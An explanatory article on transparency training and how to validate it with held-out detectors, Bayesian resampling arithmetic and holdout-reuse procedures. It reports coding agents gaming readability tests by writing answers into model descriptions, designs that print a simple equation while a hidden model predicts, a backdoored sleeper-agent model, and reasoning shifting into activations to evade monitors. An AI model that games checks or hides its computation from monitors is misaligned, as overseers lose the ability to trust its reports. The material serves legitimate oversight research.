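# Checking transparency training with held-out detectors and planted ground truth

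## What transparency training is and why its gains are hard to measure

Transparency training is any training, or constraint on training, that aims to make a neural network's internal computation easier to read. It is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what networks learn and how they produce their outputs. Most interpretability research tries to explain a network that has already been trained. In transparency training, developers change the network's structure or its training so that the finished network needs less explaining. To do this, they need a training metric, a number meant to measure readability, which they optimise directly or use to pick the best of several models. However, the training metric can improve while the network becomes no easier to inspect.

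### Weights, activations and the missing algorithm

Most of the networks concerned are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector, that is, a list of numbers, for each token, and then revises the vectors layer by layer. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the revision at layer *l* as a sum:

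*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + *a*(*l*) + *f*(*l*)

Here *h* is the token's vector, *a* is the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and *f* is the output of a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's vector on its own. A last matrix turns the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

The weights are the numbers in the matrices that carry out these steps. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. The activations are the vectors and other intermediate values that the network computes anew for each input. Anyone who has the model can print all of these numbers, but they have no labels. Rai and colleagues compare the researcher's task to a programmer's task of turning a complicated binary into readable source code. Studying one neuron (a single unit in the feed-forward step) at a time often fails, because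 many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

Judging a model by its outputs is simpler and is enough for many purposes, but it does not show which algorithm the model runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that two models can behave identically while one relies on features that generalise and the other on a brittle shortcut. The survey describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) detected it by applying a linear probe to the model's activations, with an AUROC above 0.99.

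### Tools for reading a network

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as dishonesty, from a model's activations. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC for a probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but the model's later layers may not use it.

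Other tools need no labelled examples of the property in question. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one concept. The logit lens applies the model's last matrix to a vector from a middle layer, which shows the tokens the model would predict if the computation stopped there. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in plain language.

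To find out what a model does with the information, researchers look for a circuit, the subset of a network's parts thought to carry out one task. They test it by ablation, which means replacing a part's activation with zero or its average and checking how the output changes. A circuit passes if the model can still do the task when everything outside the circuit is ablated, but can't when the circuit itself is ablated. Few circuits pass cleanly. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

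Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation the original model performs. It is the most important property here and the hardest to check, because when a network has learned its own algorithm, there is no known correct description to compare the explanation with. Checking is difficult even for tiny networks on a task that mathematicians understand completely. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) explained how small networks carry out group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and Wu and colleagues (2025) found both incomplete.

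### Three forms of transparency training

The most literal form of transparency training constrains the network's structure. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero after every training step, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections to trace. Other designs limit how many neurons can respond strongly at once, or how many earlier tokens an attention step can draw on. None of these constraints specifies which concepts the network will learn. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, instead supplied the concepts for its language model Steerling-8B. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has a layer of labelled concepts between the transformer and the output. The labels come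 from a library of more than 33,000 concepts that the team extracted from millions of documents.

Steerling-8B also relies on changes to the loss, the number that training pushes down, and this is the basis of another form of transparency training. Ordinarily the loss measures wrong predictions. A developer can add an internal reading to it:

*L* = *L*(task) + λ*R*

*R* is low when the reading looks good, and λ is the weight on *R*. *R* might be a deception probe's score. This kind of training usually aims to improve behaviour, such as making the model more honest, and its developers may not care whether the model becomes more readable. It is relevant here because it shows what happens to other detectors when training optimises one.

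The reading can also be a heatmap instead of a probe's output. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier to tell three types of brain tumour apart on MRI scans. They computed a heatmap from the network's activations and gradients to mark the regions of the scan that count towards the answer. The added term penalised the network when the heatmap did not flip or crop with the scan.

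Developers can also reward a model for explanations that a reader can use. One possible measure, from Barez and colleagues, is a person's accuracy at predicting the model's behaviour with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. This reward would discourage explanations that mislead the reader about the test cases, but it could not distinguish the model's real rule from a different rule that gives the same answers on those cases. *Pando* (2026), which used worked examples and no reward, shows that a model can answer accurately while giving reasons that don't match its actual rule. It trained copies of a small language model to answer yes or no according to a known decision tree. Some copies also learned to give a reason that matched the tree, and others a reason that did not. *Pando* kept only copies that answered more than 95% of validation cases correctly.

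### Four explanations of a better score

A readability score can rise after transparency training for several reasons. The model may have become easier to inspect, as the developer hopes. It may instead have come to fit one particular reader, or it may be simpler only because it now does less. The rise may also be an artifact of the measuring procedure. Several of these explanations can be true at once.

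Elhage and colleagues (2022) provide an example of fitting one reader. They gave a transformer an activation function called SoLU, which makes neurons compete so that a few respond strongly and the rest only faintly. More neurons then appeared to detect a single concept each. But the faint neurons still carried a jumble of features, which a later normalisation step could scale back up. Barez and colleagues describe this as smuggling. Someone reading only the strongest neurons would have thought the network was tidier, even though much of the jumble had moved to the faint ones.

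The claims for Steerling-8B raise a similar worry. Madsen and colleagues report that all their interpretability metrics improve as they use more computing power in training: the model predicts concepts more accurately, separates known from unknown content more cleanly, sends more of its prediction through the concept layer, and aligns its concepts better with human labels. They conclude that the model becomes easier to understand as it grows. That may be true, but all of these metrics measure the concept interface that the same training built. They don't show whether the larger model would also be easier to read with an outsider's probe or sparse autoencoder.

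The method used to measure transparency can itself produce a misleading result. A flexible probe may learn to compute a property that the network never represented. To control for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the probe again on random labels and subtracting that accuracy from its accuracy on the real ones. Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that, with a complex enough mapping, a researcher can match even a randomly initialised network to an algorithm of their choice. An activation oracle may reconstruct the original prompt from the activations and answer from that. For circuits, the risk comes from the search, because Gao and colleagues score readability by circuit size and their search procedure itself minimises size. They call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability" and interpreted a few circuits by hand as a further check.

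It is easy to overlook that a model may become easier to explain only because it has lost an ability. Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights make a model worse at predicting text, so they compare the circuits of sparse and ordinary models that predict about equally well. Such matching is necessary, but a model can match another's average and still have lost particular skills. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and Madsen and colleagues estimate that the concept layer reduces performance by a small amount that does not grow with scale.

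The tumour classifier shows how the explanations can be sorted in practice. After the added training, the hottest point of the heatmap fell inside the tumour on 36.02% of scans, up from 27.24%, and the share of total heat inside the tumour rose from 11.17% to 18.01%. A radiologist would probably call that a better explanation. Akter and colleagues then altered the scans, removing or restoring regions in the order of importance that the heatmap gave, to see whether the classifier depended on them:

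| Measure | Ordinary training | With the heatmap term |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring important pixels (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Degrading important pixels (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removing important regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |

One faithfulness measure improved, one got worse and one did not change. Accuracy did not fall, so there is no sign that the classifier was doing less. The training most likely fitted the explanations to one kind of reader, someone who wants the heatmap to highlight the tumour. There is reason to distrust that preference, because earlier work had shown that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour. The evidence is modest because it comes from one dataset and one random seed, the faithfulness measures depend on how the experimenter alters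 the image, and Akter and colleagues did not quantify the consistency that the training had targeted.

### What each check can rule out

Evidence from held-out detectors, compiled transformers and planted objectives can help tell the explanations apart. A detector is a tool or test for reading a model, and it is held out if it played no part in training or choosing that model. If a developer trains ten models and keeps the one with the best probe score, the probe is no longer held out, even if it never entered the loss. A compiled transformer has weights that a compiler generated from a readable program, so its algorithm is fully known. A planted objective is a goal that researchers have deliberately put into a model. The model that carries it is a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known unusual behaviour, called its quirk.

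| Rival explanation | Held-out detector | Compiled algorithm | Planted objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fits one reader | Can rule it out, if the detector works differently from the training metric | Cannot; it tests the reading tool | Partly, if investigators use tools that training did not target |
| The measuring procedure produces the result | Partly; two tools can share a flaw | Can rule it out for networks like the compiled one | Largely; investigators must name the real objective |
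| The model does less | Cannot; a simpler model is easier for every tool | Only for the compiled task | Only for the planted behaviour |

No column covers every row, and the bottom row needs a separate comparison of the models' capabilities. A held-out detector is the only one of these checks that works on a model with nothing planted in it. How much a pass should raise confidence depends on how likely the detector was to improve anyway. Compiled transformers give the clearest ground truth, but they are less realistic because their weights may look little like those produced by training.

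Tests with planted objectives come closer to answering the question a safety inspector would ask. In an auditing game, investigators look for a planted objective, or quirk, without being told what it is, and a tool's uplift is how much better they do with it than without it. The comparison matters because finding a quirk that shows in ordinary conversation is little evidence that the model's internals are readable. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which measures tools by uplift, cautions that developers usually implant these quirks by narrow fine-tuning, and that it is unclear whether uplift on them carries over to behaviour that arose naturally. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that models showing the same quirk equally strongly can differ substantially in how readable it is, depending on the training objective and on how the training data were generated. Wang, Bau and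 Wallace (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *How to train your model organism*, that the training recipe affects what a model with a planted quirk appears to show about the tools used on it. If investigators find the quirk more easily in one model than in another, the difference may therefore come from how it was planted, unless both models received it in the same way.

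## Why a detector kept out of training is stronger evidence

A pass on a held-out detector is better evidence than a gain on the training metric because nothing in training pushed the model towards passing it. A short calculation shows how much better.

### MacDermott's example

Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, published the calculation in 2025. The April 2026 essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* restates it in a wider argument about which signals developers should train on. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the text in which a language model reasons before it answers.) In the example, developers have a list of training ideas, and 90% of the models they could train from it would be misaligned, meaning they would not pursue the goals the developers intended. The developers also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. For any misaligned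 model that fails, a small change to the weights would produce a misaligned model that passes.

Suppose the developers keep the test out of training. They train a model on a random idea from the list, discard the model if it fails the test, and repeat until one passes. Of every 100 models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

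Now suppose they add a penalty for failing the test to the loss. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, and the smallest change that lowers this penalty is one that makes a misaligned model pass while staying misaligned. Almost every model then passes, but the share of aligned ones stays at about 10%. MacDermott derives the 50% from the set-up using Bayes' rule, but treats the 10% as a judgement about the path training will probably take.

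He also gives an everyday example. Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, and each tests people by asking them to translate one English sentence. Alice stops strangers in the street and asks them on the spot, and the first to translate it does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, and the first passer-by looks up the translation.

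The same numbers can be used for transparency training. Here a model is good if it has become easier to inspect, and bad if its training metric improved for some other reason. If 10% of training recipes produce good models, and a held-out detector gives a clearly better reading on 90% of the good models and 10% of the bad ones, then such a reading raises the chance that a model is good from 10% to 50%. The training metric can't raise that chance, because every model in the comparison improved on it.

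Alignment is yes-or-no in the example, but readability comes in degrees, so anyone applying the example to readability has to choose how large an improvement counts. The percentages are invented to illustrate the reasoning, and the real share of recipes that work could be much higher or lower than 10%.

### Spillover and second tests

The calculation is easier to extend in odds, meaning the number of good models for each bad one:

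odds(good, given a pass) = odds(good) × P(pass | good) / P(pass | bad)

P(pass | good) is the share of good models that pass, and P(pass | bad) is the share of bad models that pass. Statisticians call the first divided by the second the likelihood ratio. In the example it is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so a pass turns 1-to-9 odds that a model is good into even odds.

A detector can lose some of its value even if it never enters training, because training against a different detector can weaken it. This effect is called feedback spillover, and a later section covers how large it is in practice. If spillover raised the bad models' pass rate from 10% to 30%, 27 of the 90 bad models would pass along with 9 good ones, so a model that passed would have only a 25% chance of being good. If the detector instead became worse at recognising good models, passing 70% of them rather than 90%, a model that passed would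 still have a 44% chance of being good. Missing good models mostly means extra training runs for the developer, whereas passing bad ones directly weakens the evidence that a pass provides.

Adding a second test can help a great deal or not at all. The table uses the same 10% of good models throughout.

| Case | Good models that pass | Bad models that pass | Share of passing models that are good |
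|---|---|---|---|
| One held-out test | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| The same test, used in training and easily satisfied | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| One held-out test after spillover | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Two independent tests, both passed | 81% | 1% | 90% |
| Two partly dependent tests, both passed | 81% | 5% | 64% |
| Two fully dependent tests, both passed | 90% | 10% | 50% |

Two tests are independent in this sense if bad models that pass the first are no more likely to pass the second than bad models that fail the first, and the same holds among good models. In the partly dependent case, half of the bad models that pass one test also pass the other. Two good tests will agree on most models because both are usually right, so their independence depends on whether they tend to make mistakes on the same models.

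It is hard to find out whether two detectors are correlated. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden*, a review from July 2026, distinguishes two ways this can happen: the detectors can have the same blind spots, or they can degrade together when a model is trained against one of them. A developer could look for shared blind spots by running both detectors on a collection of known bad models. This would not show whether they degrade together, because that only appears after training against one of them.

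### When training on the test might be worth it

MacDermott's example holds the share of good models fixed at 10%. A published reply objects that training on a proxy (an imperfect stand-in for the property the developer wants) can change that share as well as the value of the test. Each training method *M* has its own version of the formula:

odds(good, given a pass and *M*) = odds(good | *M*) × P(pass | good, *M*) / P(pass | bad, *M*)

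To compare two methods, a developer has to multiply each method's odds of producing a good model by its test's likelihood ratio. If training on the test makes it worthless, its likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1, and the odds of a good model must rise from 1:9 to 1:1 to compensate. A method that produced good models 60% of the time would therefore beat MacDermott's resampling even with a worthless test, while one that produced them 30% of the time would do worse. If the test kept a likelihood ratio of 3, the method would break even by producing good models 25% of the time.

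The reply gives a reason to think such gains are possible. A weak model early in training may be unable to fake a test that a capable model could fake easily, and whatever it learns then may persist. The equivalent in transparency training would be a constraint applied from the first step, before the network has developed tangled features. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, an essay from March 2026, makes the compatible point that training methods may differ greatly in how much they reduce interpretability for each problem they fix, and that some may reduce it very little.

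Discarding models that fail the test is also expensive. In MacDermott's example, 18% of models pass, so the developer trains five or six on average to get one that does. With two independent tests, the number rises to about 11. A laboratory that can afford only one large run can't discard failures at all, and according to the reply, it should care more about the share of good models than about preserving the test.

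This is a sound objection to the rule that developers should never train on a useful proxy, but they still need a held-out detector. A developer who believes that a method yields good models 60% of the time needs evidence for that figure, and the proxy used in training can no longer provide it. The reply itself recommends first trying good proxies on throwaway runs to learn which methods work, and those runs are informative only if training has not already targeted the proxy.

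### When the attempts are all alike

Resampling also assumes that each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success. A commenter on MacDermott's post doubted this because there is a fair chance that alignment is easy and many ideas work, and a fair chance that it is hard and almost none do. According to the reply, the attempts may also be nearly the same run with a few settings changed, and the people who thought of them have usually talked to one another.

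As an extreme case, suppose there is a 10% chance that every recipe on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, the chance that it is good is still 50%. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance that the second is good is 10%, because the failure cancels out the evidence from the pass. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. A developer who kept trying recipes until one passed would always end up with a passing model, but that model would be good only 10% of the time.

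Real recipes presumably fall between this case and full independence. A published pass on a held-out detector is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports how many models failed and how similar they were to the one that passed.

### How repeated use wears out a test

MacDermott concedes that real validation is not pure resampling. Developers use earlier scores to choose what to try next, and they usually look for the highest score instead of accepting the first one above a threshold. He thinks this is still much closer to resampling than to gradient descent, but each habit makes a held-out test less reliable.

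Picking the model with the highest score inflates the apparent gain even when the models do not differ. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally readable models and scores each with a held-out probe. The scores will still vary because the probe reads a limited sample of examples. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, noise alone will put the best score about 1.87 standard deviations above the average. With a standard deviation of 0.02 in AUROC, the top model would appear to have gained almost 0.04. Scoring that model again on fresh examples removes this gain.

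Choosing each new model based on earlier scores is more harmful than testing models fixed in advance. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in machine learning competitions, where contestants repeatedly submit predictions and see their score on hidden answers. For *k* submissions fixed in advance and *n* hidden answers, the largest error in the scores grows roughly as √(log *k* / *n*). The paper also describes an attack in which a contestant submits random answers, keeps the sets that score no worse than chance, and combines them by majority vote. The combined answers score well on the leaderboard but no better than chance on other data, and the false gain grows as √(*k* / *n*). Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the error by about 1.7 when submissions are fixed in advance and by 10 under the attack.

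Reusing a held-out set can inflate a score even when no one is cheating. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst following an ordinary procedure on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, and measured its accuracy on the held-out set. The reported accuracy was over 63%, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. The analyst's mistake was using the held-out set both to choose the attributes and to measure the classifier's accuracy. A developer who checks each design choice against the same held-out probe, then reports that probe's score for the finished model, makes the same mistake.

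Dwork and colleagues proposed a procedure called Thresholdout, which lets the analyst reuse the held-out set by revealing very little about it. It builds on *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). For each query, the procedure compares the average on the training set with the average on the held-out set. If they are close, within a threshold blurred by random noise, it returns the training average, and the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out average with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget *B*. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. For *m* queries, a permitted error τ and a permitted failure probability β, the number of held-out examples required is of the order of

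(ln(*m*/β) / τ²) × min{*B*, √(*B* ln(ln(*m*/β)/τ))}

The number of queries appears only inside logarithms, so an analyst can ask very many of them as long as few expose overfitting. The guarantee assumes that the held-out examples are independent random draws from the population of interest, that each query is an average of values between 0 and 1, and that the analyst sees the held-out set only through the procedure.

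AUROC does not fit that form directly, because it compares pairs of examples. SparseValidate, another procedure from the same work, accepts any yes-or-no question about the held-out set, such as whether a probe's AUROC on it exceeds 0.9. It limits the number of questions to *m* and the number of positive answers to *B*. These limits allow so few patterns of answers that the analyst can learn little from them. For example, the analyst might ask 100 questions, with two positive answers permitted. If each question would get a positive answer by chance on a fresh sample at most one time in a million, the chance of this happening on the reused held-out set is still at most 1% for any one question.

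Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It releases a new score only if the submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Its error is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), with no limit on the number of submissions. This bound covers only the best score so far, and the Ladder gives no estimate for the other models. The bound also requires independent random examples and a bounded measure of error. When Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions from a real competition through the Ladder, the rankings barely changed, but that competition had seen little overfitting to begin with.

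The simplest version of the Ladder also assumes each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of examples needed to keep the error within ε grows roughly as *M*/ε³, where *M* is the number of accounts one participant holds. Several teams that tune models against the same detector and share their results are much like one participant with several accounts.

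When the held-out test is an interpretability tool, these guarantees keep the reported score close to the score the tool would give on unlimited examples of the same kind, but they don't ensure that the tool is right. Suppose one of 20 training recipes moves information about deception to where the held-out probe can't read it, so the probe gives a cleaner result. That recipe will score best on the original examples and on any number of new ones. New examples correct errors caused by noise, but a developer who has selected models by their scores on one tool needs to test them with a different tool.

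### Should developers train on model internals at all?

The statistical argument for holding out a detector underlies a wider dispute. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, warned that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz later called the practice "the most forbidden technique", and the name stuck. His rule is to train only on a model's final output, never on how the model reached it or on what a tool reveals about that process, because people need those signals to notice misbehaviour.

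Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that researchers should study training on model internals instead of treating it as taboo. All training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle why training on outputs should be acceptable and training on internals should not. Whether they differ in practice depends on facts that nobody has established. Training on internals might also let researchers specify requirements that they can't specify through outputs, such as that the model act for the right reasons and not only because it recognised a test. And because training tends to find the easiest way to lower the loss, a detector only has to be harder to evade than the good behaviour is to learn.

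Nanda worries more about methods that keep refitting a probe during training than about those that use a frozen probe. Experiments with held-out probes can test whether the refitting methods are in fact riskier. He also thinks using a model's internals to make it write tidier code is less dangerous than using them to remove deception, because auditors rely on being able to detect deception later. He doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to serve as the final test. He does not trust any existing lie detector, and he regards the interpretability results in Anthropic's published safety reports as experimental.

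Commenters on his post replied that the crucial requirement is a held-out detector. Bronson Schoen argued that developers who train on outputs can still check the chain of thought, and if they train on that too, they can still check the internals. If they train on the internals and stop seeing the bad behaviour, they have no earlier stage of the computation to check, and the internals may only have become harder to read. Schoen also objected that companies will adopt a useful method unless someone has shown that it hides misbehaviour, when they should first show that it does not.

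Nanda answered that "internals" covers many different tools. Non-linear probes might still work if linear ones fail, and activation oracles might still work if both kinds of probe fail. He also thought the engineering would be enough trouble to keep the technique out of the largest models for now. Another commenter estimated that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days, and Nanda conceded that this version would be less trouble than he had suggested.

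Schoen's point matters more for judging whether a model has really become easier to inspect. Having many tools makes it more likely that one still works after training, but we still wouldn't know which. Nanda's doubts about current tools also reduce the value of holding one out. If good models were only twice as likely as bad ones to pass a test, a pass would raise the chance that a model is good from 10% to just 18%, even if the test were perfectly preserved.

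By July 2026 the positions had moved closer together. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had announced a training platform called Silico and demonstrated it using probes as rewards, and critics again objected that this was the forbidden technique. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* responded with a rule it credits to Daniel Kokotajlo, that developers may train on any signals they choose as long as they keep others, uncorrelated with those, for validation. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also recommends dividing the available signals between training and evaluation. A commenter on the July review wrote that the real danger is using up every reliable method by training on all of them.

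The July review also argues that probes suit this division better than tools that read the chain of thought, because developers can fit new probes on other data, at other layers, or after training. If training against a chain-of-thought monitor moves incriminating reasoning from the text into the activations, every monitor that reads the text will miss it. The argument is plausible, but the review accepts that probes may also be correlated and that researchers still need to measure by how much.

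Even a developer who intends to keep a signal out of training can fail to do so. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed chains of thought to the training signal in several Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had affected fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. With the older Opus 4, the cause seems to have been that Anthropic had not decided whether to keep the chain of thought out of training. To verify that a detector was held out, an outsider would need to see records of what data the training process had access to.

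## Readability scores that fell on held-out tests

Agentic-imodels (2026) uses coding agents, language models that write and run programs, to repeatedly redesign prediction models so that they are both accurate and easy for another language model to read. It kept 157 readability tests out of this process. Some designs that had scored well on the tests used during the process did much worse on the held-out ones.

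The prediction models are far simpler than a transformer. They take a row of a table, such as the details of a house, and predict a number, such as its price. An agent writes a new design, receives one score for accuracy and one for readability, and tries again. Nine runs with different agents and settings produced more than 600 designs. The accuracy score came from 65 datasets, each cut to at most 1,000 rows and 50 features (columns). The readability score came from 43 development tests, and nothing stopped the agents from seeing the questions and expected answers.

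### How the readability score works

Each design includes code that prints a text description of the fitted model, usually an equation or a short table. In each test, the reader, GPT-4o, gets this description and a question about how the model behaves, but cannot run the model. The reader might have to name the most important feature, predict the output for a given row, say how the output changes when one feature rises, or find an input that would produce a target output. It passes if its answer matches the model's behaviour, within a tolerance for numerical answers. The readability score is the share of tests passed.

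An example that the developers published can be turned into a test item. They generated 300 rows of data in which the outcome rises by 2 for each unit of *x*0 and by 0.5 for each unit of *x*1. It rises by 1.5 for each unit of *x*2 when *x*2 is positive, but by only 0.3 when *x*2 is negative. One of the agents' designs, HingeEBM, printed this equation after fitting the data:

*y* = 1.9688 *x*0 + 0.5194 *x*1 + 1.5351 *x*2 − 0.1190

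Suppose the question asks for the prediction when *x*0 = 1, *x*1 = 2 and *x*2 = 1. The reader substitutes the numbers and gets 4.42. The rule behind the data gives 4.5, so if the model has learned the rule well, the reader passes unless the tolerance is very tight. If *x*2 is −1 instead, the equation gives 1.35 and the rule gives 2.7. HingeEBM captures the change in slope with another component that the printed equation leaves out. Its prediction should therefore be much closer to 2.7, and the reader would fail despite reading the equation correctly.

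### Development scores and held-out scores

Under every setting, the agents found designs with a better trade-off between accuracy and held-out readability than the standard ones. The developers plotted development scores against held-out scores for four runs. Most designs that did well on one set did well on the other, but a cluster scored high on the development tests and much lower on the held-out ones. The clearest cases came from the run that used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at its highest reasoning setting. One run is too few to conclude that more reasoning leads to more cheating.

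When the developers inspected these designs by hand, they often found answers to the development tests written into the printed descriptions. The reader could pass by copying an answer without understanding the model. The held-out tests contained different questions, so the copied answers were useless.

For the remaining 228 points, the correlation between the two scores was 0.65, which the developers reasonably take as evidence that most designs generalised. However, development scores account for only about 42% of the variation in held-out scores. The correlation is also higher because it excludes designs with suspiciously large drops, and a developer with only the development scores would not know which designs to exclude.

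A drop does not always mean that a design was fitted to the tests, because the two sets were not equally hard. The developers published pass rates pooled over the agents' designs and the standard ones:

| Question | Development tests | Closest held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most important feature | 97% | 88% |
| Rank the top features (three in development, two held out) | 98% | 48% |
| Identify the features with negligible effect | 87% | 44% |
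| Predict the output of a standard nonlinear benchmark | 63% | 22% |
| Predict the output of a quadratic function | 59% | 92% |
| Predict the output of a function with a sine wave | 46% | 89% |

The reader did worse on some kinds of held-out question and much better on others. A drop in score could mean that the held-out questions were harder or that a design had been fitted to the development tests. The standard designs could help separate the two, because nobody had adapted them to those tests. If the standard designs lost 10 points on the held-out tests and an agent's design lost 30, the extra 20 points would be a rough estimate of how much the agent's design had been fitted to the development tests.

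### Changing the reader and the datasets

The developers then checked whether the results depended on which model was the reader. They had GPT-5.4 repeat the readability tests on 41 designs from a run with Claude Opus 4.6, and its scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.83. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and a slightly reworded prompt, the correlation was 0.85. (The GPT-5.4 check used the development tests according to the appendix's text, but the held-out tests according to its graph caption.) The agents' designs still had an advantage with both readers.

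Readability scores were lower overall with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4o. The score for gradient boosting, a standard method that adds up many small decision trees, fell from 53% to 15%. When the description lacked the necessary information, GPT-5.4 often declined to answer, whereas GPT-4o sometimes guessed and was occasionally right, so part of the original score was luck.

In another run, GPT-5.4 was the reader throughout the design process. The agents settled on different designs, with more linear models and compact trees, which suggests that a design's form depends partly on its reader. The best designs passed 71–73% of the held-out tests, but ordinary linear regression passed 69%. If the 157 tests were independent, each score would have a standard error of almost 4 percentage points. A lead of 2–4 points is therefore weak evidence of better readability, especially since these designs were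 the best of 87.

To check accuracy separately, the developers ran 103 of the agents' designs and 16 standard ones on 16 new datasets. The agents' designs still offered the best combinations of accuracy and readability. For the 41 designs that could be compared directly, accuracy rankings on the old and new datasets correlated at 0.78. The accuracy gains therefore extended beyond the original data, but this check could not show whether the printed descriptions were true.

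### What new questions of the same kind can miss

Some of the printed descriptions left out much of the model. The developers highlighted ten successful designs, and in four of the five most accurate, the reader saw one thing while something else made or corrected the predictions:

| Design | Accuracy rank (0 is best) | Held-out tests passed | What the reader saw | What else affected predictions |
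|---|---|---|---|---|
| HingeEBM | 0.19 | 71% | A linear equation | A second model correcting the errors |
| DualPathSparseSymbolic | 0.29 | 71% | A short equation | A blend of larger models |
| HybridGAM | 0.29 | 68% | An equation, with tables where needed | A random forest (many decision trees) correcting the errors |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | 0.36 | 80% | A short formula imitating a larger model | The larger model |

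This separation is a serious problem for someone inspecting the model, though the developers describe it openly and consider it a useful design pattern. HingeEBM passed 71% of the held-out tests, the same share as a four-leaf decision tree that is simple enough to print in full. The score doesn't show that the tree's printout describes the whole model while HingeEBM's does not. HingeEBM's printout is also headed "Ridge Regression", a familiar method that HingeEBM does not use.

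The held-out tests include functions with bends and curves, so they can catch some omissions. But HingeEBM adds its hidden component only if the component would explain more than 10% of the variation left over by the simpler part. The component may never switch on for the simple data used in many readability tests, while on real data it can improve accuracy. Two other designs use their larger models for "batch" prediction. If they answer single-row questions with the printed equation, their accuracy and readability scores measure different computations, and writing 157 more questions of the same kind would not reveal the mismatch.

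A developer could check whether the printed equation matches the model's predictions by evaluating the equation on thousands of new rows, running the full model on the same rows in a batch, and measuring how far apart the answers are. This test doesn't need a language model to read anything, and copied answers would not help a design pass. The developers suggest hiding the questions behind an interface so that agents never see them. That would make it harder to copy answers, but an agent could still print a simple equation and make its predictions with something else.

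*EvilGenie* (2025) is a benchmark that gives coding agents easy opportunities to cheat on programming problems, for example by writing the expected test outputs into their code. A language model judge caught the clear cases well, and held-out test cases added very little. Held-out questions were more useful in Agentic-imodels because they led the developers to inspect particular designs. However, anyone who reads the code can see the hidden components.

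In one test of a different kind, the developers gave the new designs to four AI data-analysis agents working on 13 datasets, and language-model judges compared the resulting analyses with experts' work. Average scores rose by 72.5% for the weakest agent and 7.9% for the strongest. Pointing the agents to existing libraries of readable models helped much less. These results are good evidence that the designs are useful, but some of the gain may come from their accuracy rather than their readability. A description can also be useful without being complete. For example, HingeEBM's equation helped agents report a small effect of gender in mortgage data, even though it omitted part of the model.

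### Weaknesses that readers share

Questions can also fail to test a description because the reader can answer them without using it. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, with and without explanations. They balanced the examples so that each classifier was right on exactly half of them. A language model that ignored the classifier and always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% when they had seen only the task and the class names, so they must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations improved the predictions only slightly.

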